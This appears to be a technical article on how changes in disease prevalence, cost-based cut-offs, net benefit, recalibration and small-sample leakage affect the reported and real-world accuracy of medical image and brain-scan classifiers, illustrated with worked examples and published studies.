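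Saerens and colleagues assume that researchers choose people for the sample only by whether they have the disease, not by their measurements. Biesheuvel's random draws from the patients without a clot meet this condition. A collection of biopsied moles doesn't, because doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so the harmless moles in it look more like cancer than harmless moles usually do.

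*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes populations in which the disease becomes more common at some ages and rarer at others while overall prevalence stays the same. The prior odds are then equal in both populations, so the formula makes no correction, even though the probabilities are wrong for people of almost every age.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the assumption holds and a classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0 for healthy people, an average of 2 for sick people, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Placing the cut-off at the midpoint, 1, gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84% each, because the cut-off is one standard deviation from each average and 84% of a bell curve lies on the same side of such a point as its centre.

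The midpoint is the most accurate cut-off when half the people are sick. A score of 1 is equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a person with that score is as likely to be sick as healthy. At 5% prevalence, a person with the same score has only a 5% chance of being sick, so clearing them would improve accuracy. To maximise accuracy, the classifier should flag only people who are more likely to be sick than healthy, which at this prevalence requires a likelihood ratio above 19. For these two curves, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(2x − 2), which reaches 19 at x = 2.47.

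At that cut-off, specificity rises to 99%, sensitivity falls to 32%, and accuracy rises from 84% to 96%. Among 1,000 people, false alarms fall from 151 to 6, but the classifier finds 16 of the 50 sick people instead of 42. Its accuracy is only one point higher than if it flagged nobody.

Moving the cut-off from the midpoint to 2.47 avoids about 144 false alarms but misses 26 more cases, or one more missed case for every 5.5 false alarms avoided. The 2.47 cut-off is more accurate, but it is the better choice only if missing a case is less than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

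### Weighing misses against false alarms

The same reasoning gives the best cut-off for any pair of costs. Let q be a person's probability of disease. Clearing the person has an expected cost of q × the cost of a miss, and flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is better when the first is larger, which happens when:

q > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

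The cost of a miss or a false alarm is the extra harm it does compared with the right decision for that person. If the two are equally bad, the right cut-off is a 50% probability of disease, which also maximises accuracy. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 in 20, or 5%. As Elkan points out, it can be rational to treat the less likely possibility as true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

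When the probabilities are right for the local population, the costs alone determine this cut-off, and prevalence affects it only through the probabilities. A cut-off on the raw score has to take account of both. Applied to the two bell curves at 5% prevalence, the rule gives:

| A miss is as bad as | Probability cut-off | Score cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 people | Accuracy |
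|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 2.47 | 32% | 99% | 6 | 96% |
| 5 false alarms | 17% | 1.67 | 63% | 95% | 45 | 94% |
| 10 false alarms | 9% | 1.32 | 75% | 91% | 89 | 90% |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 151 | 84% |
| 50 false alarms | 2% | 0.52 | 93% | 70% | 288 | 71% |

At 5% prevalence, the midpoint is the best cut-off exactly when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A health service that takes a classifier from a study in which half the participants had the disease, and keeps its cut-off, is therefore treating a miss as 19 times as bad, perhaps without knowing it. That ratio may be about right, or even too low, for a serious disease with a cheap and harmless follow-up test, but it may be far too high if the follow-up is an operation.

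Elkan's paper shows that balancing the training data has, in theory, the same effect as lowering the cut-off. If 5% of a sample has the disease, throwing away 18 of every 19 healthy people and using the ordinary 50% cut-off leads to the same decisions as keeping everyone and using a 5% cut-off. Elkan recommends keeping the data as they are and working out the cut-off from the probabilities, partly because rebalancing has little effect on what several standard methods learn.

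In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) applied the cost rule to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measured costs as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, which they put at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that is found and treated, and 5% for an unnecessary operation on a benign tumour. Finding a cancer therefore prevents 80 such outcomes per 100 women and a false alarm causes 5, so the best cut-off is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

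In the study's data, where 41% of the tumours were malignant, the 6% cut-off gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%. A cut-off of 31% minimised the number of errors, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. By the study's cost figures, errors among 1,000 such women would lead to about 18 deaths or severe illnesses at the 6% cut-off and about 44 at the 31% cut-off.

The cost figures are rough, and Wynants and colleagues expect them to differ between places. Where specialists have long waiting lists, for example, a false alarm also delays the treatment of someone who needs it. Wynants and colleagues object more strongly to choosing the cut-off that works best in one dataset. This usually treats both errors as equally bad without anyone having decided that they are. Another sample from the same population would also give a different cut-off, especially if the samples are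 small.

### Net benefit

Once a service has chosen a probability cut-off, it can judge a classifier by its net benefit, which counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms at the exchange rate that the cut-off implies:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × (cut-off ÷ (1 − cut-off))

Here N is the number of people tested. At a cut-off of 5%, the exchange rate is 1 to 19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one case found. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding 30 cases per 1,000 people tested with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

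For the two bell curves at 5% prevalence, if a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the midpoint has a net benefit of 34 per 1,000 people and the most accurate cut-off has a net benefit of 16. If the two errors are equally bad, the most accurate cut-off has a net benefit of 10 per 1,000 and the midpoint has −109, which is much worse than not testing.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) explains the method with 100 men who have raised PSA levels, 25 of whom have an aggressive prostate cancer. Biopsying only the 72 men with a high level of a new marker, instead of all 100, would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers. A doctor willing to do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer has a cut-off of 10%. At that cut-off, biopsying everyone is slightly better, with a net benefit of 16.7% against 16.4% for using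 the marker. At a cut-off of 20%, using the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5% against 6.3%.

Because the exchange rate is subjective, Vickers and colleagues calculate the net benefit over a range of reasonable cut-offs and plot the results as a decision curve. In their example, a urologist thinks that nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy and that few men with a risk above 20% would refuse one. Using the marker has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone only at cut-offs above about 11%, so whether it is worth using depends on the patient's preferences. A classifier with the highest net benefit over the whole range would be a good choice whatever those preferences are.

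A strong research finding can look modest when judged by net benefit. The E2P Simulator, a free web tool, converts the difference between two groups in a study into the results to expect at a realistic prevalence. One of its examples is a psychological test on which the average scores of people with depression and healthy people differ by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect. The example assumes a prevalence of 8% and flags people whose risk is at least 15%, a cut-off that treats a missed case as nearly six times as bad as a false alarm.

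The test then has a sensitivity of 0.31 and a precision of 0.22. Of 1,000 people, 80 have depression, and the test flags 25 of them along with 92 people who don't have it. Its net benefit is 9 per 1,000. The test is weak partly because people's scores vary from one occasion to the next and psychiatrists often disagree about who has depression. With perfectly reliable scores and diagnoses, the simulator estimates a sensitivity of 0.63 and a precision of 0.34.

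The results would look very different in a study where half the participants had depression. The same test with the same 15% cut-off would have a net benefit of 413 per 1,000, but flagging everyone without testing them would give 412.

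## Experiments that change only the prevalence

Real classifiers' scores don't follow neat bell curves, and their probabilities are seldom exactly right, even in the sample used to develop them. Researchers have therefore tested how a change in prevalence affects working classifiers on real medical images. They take a labelled test set, randomly remove images of one class until the classes are in the desired ratio, and run the same classifier on the rest. Because the removal is random, the experiment is designed to change only the prevalence.

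### Thirty medical image tasks

Godau and colleagues ran this experiment on all 30 of their image classification tasks. They tested each classifier on a development test set in which the classes were equally common, then on deployment sets with class ratios of up to 10 to 1.

Calibration got worse as the gap between the two prevalences grew. A classifier calibrated on equal classes gives a probability of 50% to an image that is equally typical of both, but when one class is 10 times as common as the other, the probability of the rarer class should be about 9%. Temperature scaling, the most common repair for neural networks, can't fix this because it divides the logarithm of the predicted odds by a single number, which makes all the predictions more or less extreme but leaves 50% at 50%.

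The best cut-offs also moved away from those tuned on the development set, as the bell-curve example predicts. In that example, when one class outnumbers the other 10 to 1, keeping the midpoint cut-off gives an error rate of 16%, compared with 6.5% for the best cut-off.

Finally, accuracy in development was a poor guide to accuracy in deployment. The two differed by up to 0.18 for the original classifiers and by up to 0.41 after recalibration to the new prevalence. These are absolute differences, which include rises in accuracy, so the larger one is weak evidence about whether recalibration helped. A classifier that always chose the more common class would classify 50% of the images correctly in a balanced set and 91% (10 in 11) at a ratio of 10 to 1, a rise of 0.41. Recalibration pushes a weak classifier towards this behaviour because it raises the odds of the common class for every image.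 The large difference mostly shows that accuracy on a balanced test set can't be carried over to an unbalanced one.

Under the accuracy formula for a two-class task, the difference of 0.18 requires sensitivity and specificity to be about 44 percentage points apart.

Godau and colleagues propose a workflow with five steps, none of which needs labelled images from the new place until the last:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the new place, for example from medical records or epidemiological studies, and check that the disease causes the image and not the other way round.
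2. Recalibrate the classifier on the labelled development data, weighting each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one. If the development set was balanced and the new ratio is 10 to 1, the common class gets a weight of 1.82 and the rare class 0.18. The recalibration fits a shift for each class as well as a temperature, and the shift is what moves 50% to 9%.
3. Choose a score that can take the new prevalence into account. They use the expected cost, which multiplies each kind of error by its cost and by the prevalence of the class it affects.
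4. Set the decision rule for the new prevalence. With recalibrated probabilities and equally bad errors, this just means choosing the most probable class.
5. Validate the adjusted classifier on data from the new place.

On average, the workflow's expected cost was 25% lower than that of current practice. If both types of error are equally bad, the expected cost is the error rate, so a 25% reduction would mean, for example, 6 errors per 100 images instead of 8.

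The workflow's success depends on how accurately it estimates the new prevalence. The extended version of the study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds experiments on this step and reports that researchers can estimate the prevalence accurately and reliably from the data.

### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

Recalibration can improve probabilities and decisions, but it can't make a classifier better at telling sick people from healthy ones. The RARE25 competition shows this limit for a very rare disease. Doctors regularly examine people with Barrett's oesophagus through an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera, to catch cancer early, but very few of the images show cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* reports how well 11 teams from seven countries did at finding those images.

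The organisers gave the teams 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed early cancer or its immediate precursor. They kept back a test set of 23,176 normal images and 3,232 cancer images, a prevalence of 12%. They then drew 1,000 new test sets from it, each with all the normal images and just enough randomly chosen cancer images to give one for every 100 normal images. The main score was precision at the cut-off where a model detected 90% of the cancer images.

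The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had a precision of 0.320 on the full test set. On the re-sampled sets the median was 0.035. The classifier and the normal images were the same both times, and the arithmetic predicts almost all of the fall:

| | Full test set | Re-sampled to 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer images | 3,232 | 232 |
| Normal images | 23,176 | 23,176 |
| Cancer images flagged, at 90% sensitivity | 2,909 | 209 |
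| Normal images flagged | 6,181 | 6,181 |
| Precision | 32% | 3.3% |

On the full set, 2,909 true positives make up 32% of the flagged images, so the other 6,181 are false alarms, or 27% of the normal images. Removing most of the cancer images doesn't change the number of false alarms. The predicted precision of 3.3% is slightly below the measured 3.5%, probably because the cut-off that finds 90% of the cancers varies slightly between small samples of cancer images.

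No team reached a precision of 4% on the re-sampled sets, although the winner's AUROC on the full test set was 0.92. The winning team had recalibrated its system for a ratio of 100 to 1, citing Godau and colleagues, but this couldn't improve the main score, precision at 90% sensitivity. That score depends only on how the system ranks the images, and recalibrating a two-class system raises or lowers the probabilities without changing the ranking.

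Much of the low precision comes from requiring 90% sensitivity. The best median AUPRC on the re-sampled sets was 0.53, which a system could not reach if it performed poorly at every cut-off. Every team's system found the advanced cancers, which are easy to see, and ranked them above nearly all the normal images. Most systems struggled with the faintest early cancers. A system can find enough of them to reach 90% sensitivity only with a cut-off so low that it also flags thousands of normal images.

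The organisers point out that no team tried training on normal images alone and flagging anything unusual. They suggest that such a system might cope better with a change in prevalence because it wouldn't depend on a few cancer images. It might well rank the faint cancers higher. But at 90% sensitivity, it would still have to flag fewer than 1% of the normal images, instead of 27%, for most of the images it flagged to show cancer.

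### Estimating prevalence without labels

RARE25's organisers chose the ratio of 100 to 1. A hospital starting to use a classifier must estimate its own prevalence, usually before it knows which patients are sick. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) identifies two dominant ways of estimating prevalence from a classifier's output alone.

The confusion-matrix method, which Saerens and colleagues compared with their own, works back from the share of people the classifier flags:

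prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The sensitivity and the false-positive rate come from the development data. The method divides by the difference between them, so a poor classifier magnifies errors in the share flagged. With a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%, the difference is 0.68, and an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of 1.5 points in the estimated prevalence. With 60% and 40%, the difference is 0.2, and the same error becomes 5 points.

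Expectation-maximisation, the method of Saerens and colleagues, alternates between correcting everyone's probability and averaging the results to find the prevalence that makes the new measurements most likely. It uses each person's probability instead of just the flag, so it discards less information, but it needs probabilities that were right for the development sample. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) supplies theory to explain why experiments have found this estimate robust. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a third method and reports that it consistently beats expectation-maximisation on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

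Both standard methods assume that only the prevalence has changed. Suppose the true prevalence is 5% and a hospital's different scanner lowers the specificity of the bell-curve classifier from 84% to 79%. The classifier flags 24.2% of people instead of 19.4%, and the formula estimates a prevalence of 12% instead of 5%. A correction based on that estimate would start from prior odds 2.6 times too high. If the new scanner had instead raised the specificity to 89%, the formula would give a prevalence of −2%, and the hospital could tell that something was wrong because prevalence can't be negative.

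Mistaking a change in prevalence for a change of scanner also does harm. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a correction for new scanners that adjusts the scores of new images until their distribution matches that of a reference set. A change in prevalence also changes the distribution, so the survey suggests using the method to detect such changes too. But if a hospital used it as a correction after prevalence fell, the classifier would keep flagging the same share of people. If the classifier had flagged half of a sample in which half the people were sick, it would flag half of a population with 5% prevalence, and at least nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

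Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tried to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images without using labels. Their method compares the classifier's outputs on new images with its outputs on a reference set, and does the same for general image features extracted by a network trained on images without diagnoses. If either differs, the method estimates the new prevalence, re-samples the reference set to match it, and compares again. If the features now agree, it attributes the difference to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the outputs show whether the prevalence has changed as well.

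The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating each change by re-sampling. Comparing outputs was the best way to detect a change in prevalence. But it detected less than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, and only 25% of the changes of mammography scanner with 250 examinations, while comparing features detected at least 80%. The complete method correctly identified a pure prevalence change 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. When prevalence and something else had both changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

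These are good results for a method that uses no diagnoses, but screening is a harder setting. If the prevalence of a disease falls from 2% to 1%, a sample of 500 images will have only about 5 fewer from sick patients. A hospital could miss this change, even though it would halve the precision.

A small number of true diagnoses avoids the problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that checking for a prevalence shift takes fewer diagnoses than checking whether the link between measurements and disease has changed, because only the share of sick people has to be estimated. If a hospital gave the reference examination to 500 randomly chosen people and 25 were sick, it could estimate the prevalence at roughly 3 to 7%. That estimate would be valid even if the scanner had changed.

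### Estimating performance without labels

Some researchers try to estimate a classifier's performance directly, without estimating the prevalence. If the classifier's probabilities are right, its average confidence in its decisions equals its accuracy. A classifier with an average confidence of 84% should classify 84% of people correctly, and researchers can make this estimate without knowing which decisions are correct.

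Average confidence is a much better estimate of accuracy than of precision. When the classifier with the two bell curves is calibrated on a sample in which half the people are sick, then used without correction at 5% prevalence, its average confidence and its accuracy are both still 84%. Among the people it flags, its average confidence is 74% but only 22% are sick, so the confidence overstates precision by more than a factor of three.

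Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, built a tool that makes such estimates more reliable. Ordinary recalibration applies the same adjustment to every decision, although classifiers tend to be too sure when they choose a common class and not sure enough when they choose a rare one. The tool fits a separate adjustment for each class that the classifier can choose. The researchers tested it on three classification tasks with 197 changes to the images, among them seven collections of skin photographs from different institutions. The average error, in percentage points, fell for every score:

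| Score estimated without labels | One adjustment for all classes | Separate adjustment for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AUROC | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| F1 score | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

An average error of 27 points makes an estimate of precision nearly useless, and precision is the score a screening service most needs to predict. Most of these tests changed image quality, not the mix of classes, so prevalence explains only part of the error at best. Li and colleagues did change the mix in one test, keeping only the two classes that had been rarest in training. The separate adjustments reduced the error in the estimated accuracy from 27 points to 22, which still leaves the estimate far too inaccurate to rely on.

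Better initial calibration would help all of these methods. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and compared ways of keeping the probabilities right when the data change. Averaging several models helped, as did starting from a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch. Methods that improved calibration on the changed data often made it worse on the original data.

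Prevalence changed in four of the eight tasks, and in all four something else changed too, such as the scanner, the patients or the country. The study therefore can't show how much of the miscalibration came from the change in prevalence. It does suggest that prevalence seldom changes alone outside re-sampling experiments.

### Differences that re-sampling leaves out

In RARE25, a University of Tokyo team's classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.77 on a separate set of images from the organisers. Prevalence can't explain this fall, because random re-sampling changes the AUROC only by chance. The new images must have been harder for the classifier. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, while 12 centres contributed to the organisers' sets.

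*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. The system recommends a needle biopsy, suggests that none is needed, or passes the image to a radiologist. The researchers developed it on 5,000 images, 71.5% of them malignant. By re-weighting the results, they calculated that the precision of its biopsy recommendations would fall from 95% at a prevalence of 70% to 29% at 5%. They then tested the system on new data.

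They then applied the system, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection, of which 38% were malignant:

| | Original collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images passed to a radiologist | 31% | 84% |

The lower prevalence may have caused some of the calibration error, but it can't have lowered the AUROC. The two collections came from different sources, and the researchers had to crop the lumps using boxes in one and traced outlines in the other. They describe their re-weighting as isolating the mathematical effect of prevalence. It gives the right precision for a population whose lumps look like those in the first collection, but the lumps in the second collection looked different.

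A correction for prevalence can improve results even when prevalence isn't the problem. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained nine networks to find pneumonia in a widely used set of children's chest X-rays. They chose each cut-off to give the highest balanced accuracy on validation images from the training data. On the official test set, these cut-offs gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.787, while the best possible cut-offs, chosen using the test labels, gave 0.870. Choosing cut-offs that flagged a share of images equal to an assumed prevalence of pneumonia raised balanced accuracy to 0.863, closing 92% of the gap.

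A difference in prevalence alone can't explain the change in the best cut-off for balanced accuracy, because balanced accuracy is calculated only from sensitivity and specificity. The scores themselves must have changed. A separate program could distinguish training images from test images with an AUROC of 0.70, and 0.90 for the normal X-rays, where 0.50 would be guessing. The networks found nearly all the pneumonia in the test set but wrongly flagged more than a third of the normal X-rays. Limiting the share of images flagged removed many of those false alarms, whatever had caused them. Vangala and colleagues don't recommend the method as a general rule, because it needs a credible estimate of the prevalence from another source.

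The same study shows that a re-sampling experiment can completely miss a fault in the data. The researchers trained another program only on properties of the image files, such as their dimensions and compression settings, without the X-rays themselves. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 within the training data, apparently because the normal and pneumonia images had been processed differently. On the official test set it was 0.496, no better than guessing. If the researchers had randomly discarded pneumonia images from the training data until only 5% remained, the program's balanced accuracy would still have been about 0.99, because the file properties would still have distinguished the normal images from the pneumonia images.

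## How small samples inflate reported accuracy

Re-sampling experiments assume that a classifier's original accuracy was correct. If accuracy falls on external validation, the original figure may have been too high, in which case the classifier would do worse than reported on new people at any prevalence. Small studies are prone to overestimating accuracy because their results vary widely by chance, information about the test people often leaks into the classifier, and journals prefer good results.

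### Chance

A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% gets 35 out of 50 people right on average. But about 8% of the time, it gets 40 or more right by chance, which gives a reported accuracy of at least 80%.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value. If half the people tested have the condition and the study reports 80%, the intervals are:

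| People tested | Interval for accuracy | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67–89% | 61–91% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 67–89% |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 76–83% |

The confidence interval for sensitivity is wider because sensitivity is estimated only from the people with the condition. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

Cross-validation adds to the uncertainty because each round trains a slightly different classifier. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured its errors by comparing cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on separate data, using simulated data and real brain scans. With 100 observations, binomial sampling error alone would put the result within 7 percentage points of the truth 90% of the time, but the actual range was about 10 points either way. It was about 15 points with 30 observations, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. Across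 642 brain-imaging studies, the median sample size was 89.

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty in a classifier's accuracy from how much its scores vary between rounds of cross-validation. Varoquaux found that the resulting range is at best about 70% as wide as it should be, because the rounds share most of their training data.

Small studies report higher accuracy on average than large ones. Chance alone can't explain this, because it lowers results as often as it raises them, so something must also favour high results.

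### Choosing features on the test data

A brain scan provides thousands of measurements, and researchers usually keep only those that differ most between sick and healthy people. Suppose a study has 50 people and 1,000 measurements, none related to the disease. About 50 will still differ between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers pick those 50 using everyone's data and then cross-validate, data from the people left out in each round has already influenced the choice. The chance differences therefore appear in the test people too, and the classifier seems to work on people it has never seen.

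This is called leakage. Researchers can prevent it by testing on people set aside before any of the work began, or by using nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of measurements and settings in every round using only the people in that round's training set.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested validation methods on simulated people, each with 50 random measurements. They assigned half the people to each of two groups, so an unbiased test should give an accuracy of 50%. They varied the sample from 20 to 1,000 people and ran each test 50 times. Choosing measurements and settings on the whole sample before cross-validating gave accuracies well above 50%. The error was largest in the smallest samples but was still present at 1,000 people. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave about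 50% at every size.

The researchers then nested one step at a time. Choosing the measurements on the whole sample inflated the reported accuracy much more than choosing the classifier's settings on it, though they note that this might not hold for classifiers that rely less on selecting measurements.

They also simulated data with a real difference between the groups. The nested estimate rose with sample size, as expected when a classifier has more examples to learn from, and levelled off at about 77% with 700 people. With fewer than 60 people, the leaky method often gave an accuracy of 100%.

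Vabalas and colleagues examined 55 studies that tried to identify autistic people by machine learning, with a median sample of 80. Reported accuracy tended to fall, rather than rise, as samples grew. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half the variation in reported accuracy. Either leakage or selective publication would produce this pattern.

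Leakage can also occur when each analysis is sound on its own, if researchers try several and report the best. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard analyses on scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places, after swapping the labels in every other session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. The results ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best analysis scored 71% with only four.

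A researcher can sometimes make a new classifier look better than an old one by changing how many times cross-validation is repeated. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues made pairs of equally good classifiers by adding a random change to one and subtracting the same change from the other, then compared each pair with a common significance test. On one large set of children's brain scans, repeating the cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of "significant" differences by 49 percentage points on average.

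### Depression classifiers tested on a few people

In a 2018 competition, 49 teams tried to distinguish people with depression from healthy people using brain scans of 2,240 participants. Their accuracies on a large independent test set ranged from 60% to 65%, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, 2021) used the competition's data to test whether small samples alone could produce such high figures.

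They kept 934 people with depression and 934 without. A simple classifier trained and tested on all of them had an accuracy of 61%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 people, balanced between the two groups, and repeated the study on each sample as if it were the only one available. In separate experiments, they made only the training set or only the test set small. The lowest and highest accuracies were:

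| What was small | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10–95% | 35–81% |
| Only the training set | 32–69% | 51–70% |
| Only the test set | 35–95% | 51–79% |

Small training sets sometimes produced poor classifiers, but none of them scored much above 61% when tested on 300 people. The high accuracies came from small test sets. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed showed the same spread in accuracy, so the effect does not depend on depression or brain scans.

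The 95% is the best of 1,000 draws, so a typical small study would find a lower accuracy. Of the studies with 20 people, 13% had an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with 2% of those with 100. If 1,000 research teams each ran a study with 20 people and journals accepted only accuracies of 70% or more, about 130 studies would be published. All of them would overstate the 61% by at least nine points, even though no team had made a mistake.

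### Publication and recent practice

Nobody can count the unpublished studies directly, but the published ones give some evidence of selection. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, examined 515 studies published that year that looked for links between brain measurements and psychological traits or diagnoses. The median sample was 101 people, or 80 in studies that apparently collected new data. They consider 0.2 an optimistic estimate of the usual correlation, and a study of 101 people has only about a 50% chance of detecting one that strong. Yet 96% of the studies reported at least one significant link.

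Another possible reason, besides selective publication, is that a study that tests many links will probably find one by luck. Both problems should be smaller when researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 81% reported a significant link, compared with 97% of the rest, although the two groups had samples of about the same size. Only 5% of the studies were preregistered, and most of the 515 didn't build classifiers, so this is indirect evidence about reported accuracy.

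Reviews of classifiers suggest that the same faults persist. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2026) found that most of the studies it covered had fewer than 100 participants. Many of the studies chose their measurements on the full dataset before splitting it for cross-validation, the step that did the most harm in the 2019 simulations.

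External validation has become easier to find, with mixed results. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) compares internal and external results study by study. A classifier using electrical recordings from the scalp was 99.7% accurate internally and 99.9% accurate on recordings from another university. A speech classifier's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and a handwriting and movement classifier's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training. Prevalence can't explain either fall because AUROC and balanced accuracy don't depend on it. Inflated internal scores could explain them, but so could real differences between languages and recording equipment.

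### Why more varied samples can lower accuracy

Larger studies usually pool scans from several hospitals, with a wider range of ages and several types of scanner. The lower accuracy they report may therefore come partly from a harder task. Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, using two collections of scans of autistic and non-autistic people, ABIDE and the Healthy Brain Network.

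The researchers first estimated each person's probability of an autism diagnosis from their age, sex and scanning site alone. They paired each autistic person with a non-autistic person who had nearly the same probability, which left 290 people in ABIDE and 126 in the Healthy Brain Network. They sorted the pairs into ten groups of similar people, trained a classifier on every possible combination of five groups, and tested it on each of the other five. Because of the pairing, half the people in every group were autistic, so changes in prevalence could not affect the results.

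In ABIDE, the AUROC fell as the people in the test set differed more from those in the training set (a correlation of −0.67). In cross-validation, it also fell as the people in the training set became more varied (−0.63). Statistical corrections for age, sex and site only slightly weakened the first correlation.

The Healthy Brain Network showed the opposite, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.43. Sex is the likely reason, since 36% of its participants were female, compared with under 2% (5 of 290) in ABIDE. When the researchers analysed males and females separately, performance fell with variety in both groups. Variety affects performance, but these results don't show that more of it always lowers accuracy. Varoquaux also cites a study in which pooling scans from many sites improved the prediction of autism.

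A classifier trained on similar people in ABIDE did better in cross-validation than one trained on varied people, but worse on the people left out. A small study of young men scanned at one hospital can therefore report an accuracy that is right for other young men at that hospital but too high for everyone else. Neither ordinary nor nested cross-validation would reveal this problem. Variety can't explain Flint's results, however, because the small samples there were drawn at random from the same pool as the large one.

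Pooling data from different sites can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the disease. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (2024) reports a balanced accuracy of about 62% for depression in 5,365 people from many sites. After the researchers adjusted the measurements to remove differences between sites, it fell to about 52%, close to guessing. The classifier had probably learned partly to recognise which sites contributed more patients or more healthy people. The adjustment may also have removed some real signs of depression, so 52% may be too low.

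### How many people an external validation needs

A small external sample can also make a good classifier look bad. In *Power and reproducibility in the external validation of brain-phenotype predictions*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) ran more than 900 million simulations on real brain-imaging data. Their models predicted measurements such as age or memory scores from brain scans. They varied the sizes of the training and external samples to see how often an external test would detect a real relationship.

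*In probing brain-behavior nexus, big datasets are better* (Locklear, 2024) reports that published studies had median sample sizes of 129 people for training and 108 for external testing. Those samples were large enough to detect a strong relationship, such as that between the brain and age. But they had a 51% chance of missing a moderate relationship, such as that between the brain and working memory, and a 91% chance of missing a weak one, such as that between the brain and attention problems. Researchers may need hundreds or thousands of people to detect the weaker relationships.

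Suppose half the people in an external sample have the condition, and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that a classifier is more accurate than a coin toss. They need about 50 people if the classifier's true accuracy is 70%, about 200 if it is 60%, and about 800 if it is 55%.

When the condition is rare, the sample must be much larger still. An external sample of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 5% contains only 50 cases, so an observed sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 67–89%, as wide as in a study of 100 people, half of whom have the condition. The specificity estimate would be much more precise because it comes from the other 950 people.

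Studies still need more people even when their measurements are better. Bijsterbosch (2026) notes in *Balancing sample size and scan duration in functional MRI studies* that, in Rosenblatt's study, longer scans improved predictions within the original data but not in the external data.

### Telling inflation from a prevalence shift

A reader can often distinguish the two explanations by comparing sensitivity and specificity, since a pure prevalence shift lowers neither. Inflation lowers one or both in any new sample, including one with the original prevalence. Suppose a study in which half the people have the disease reports 80% for both rates:

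| Score | Original study | Prevalence shift to 5%, rates correct | Rates really 60%, prevalence 5% | Rates really 60%, prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
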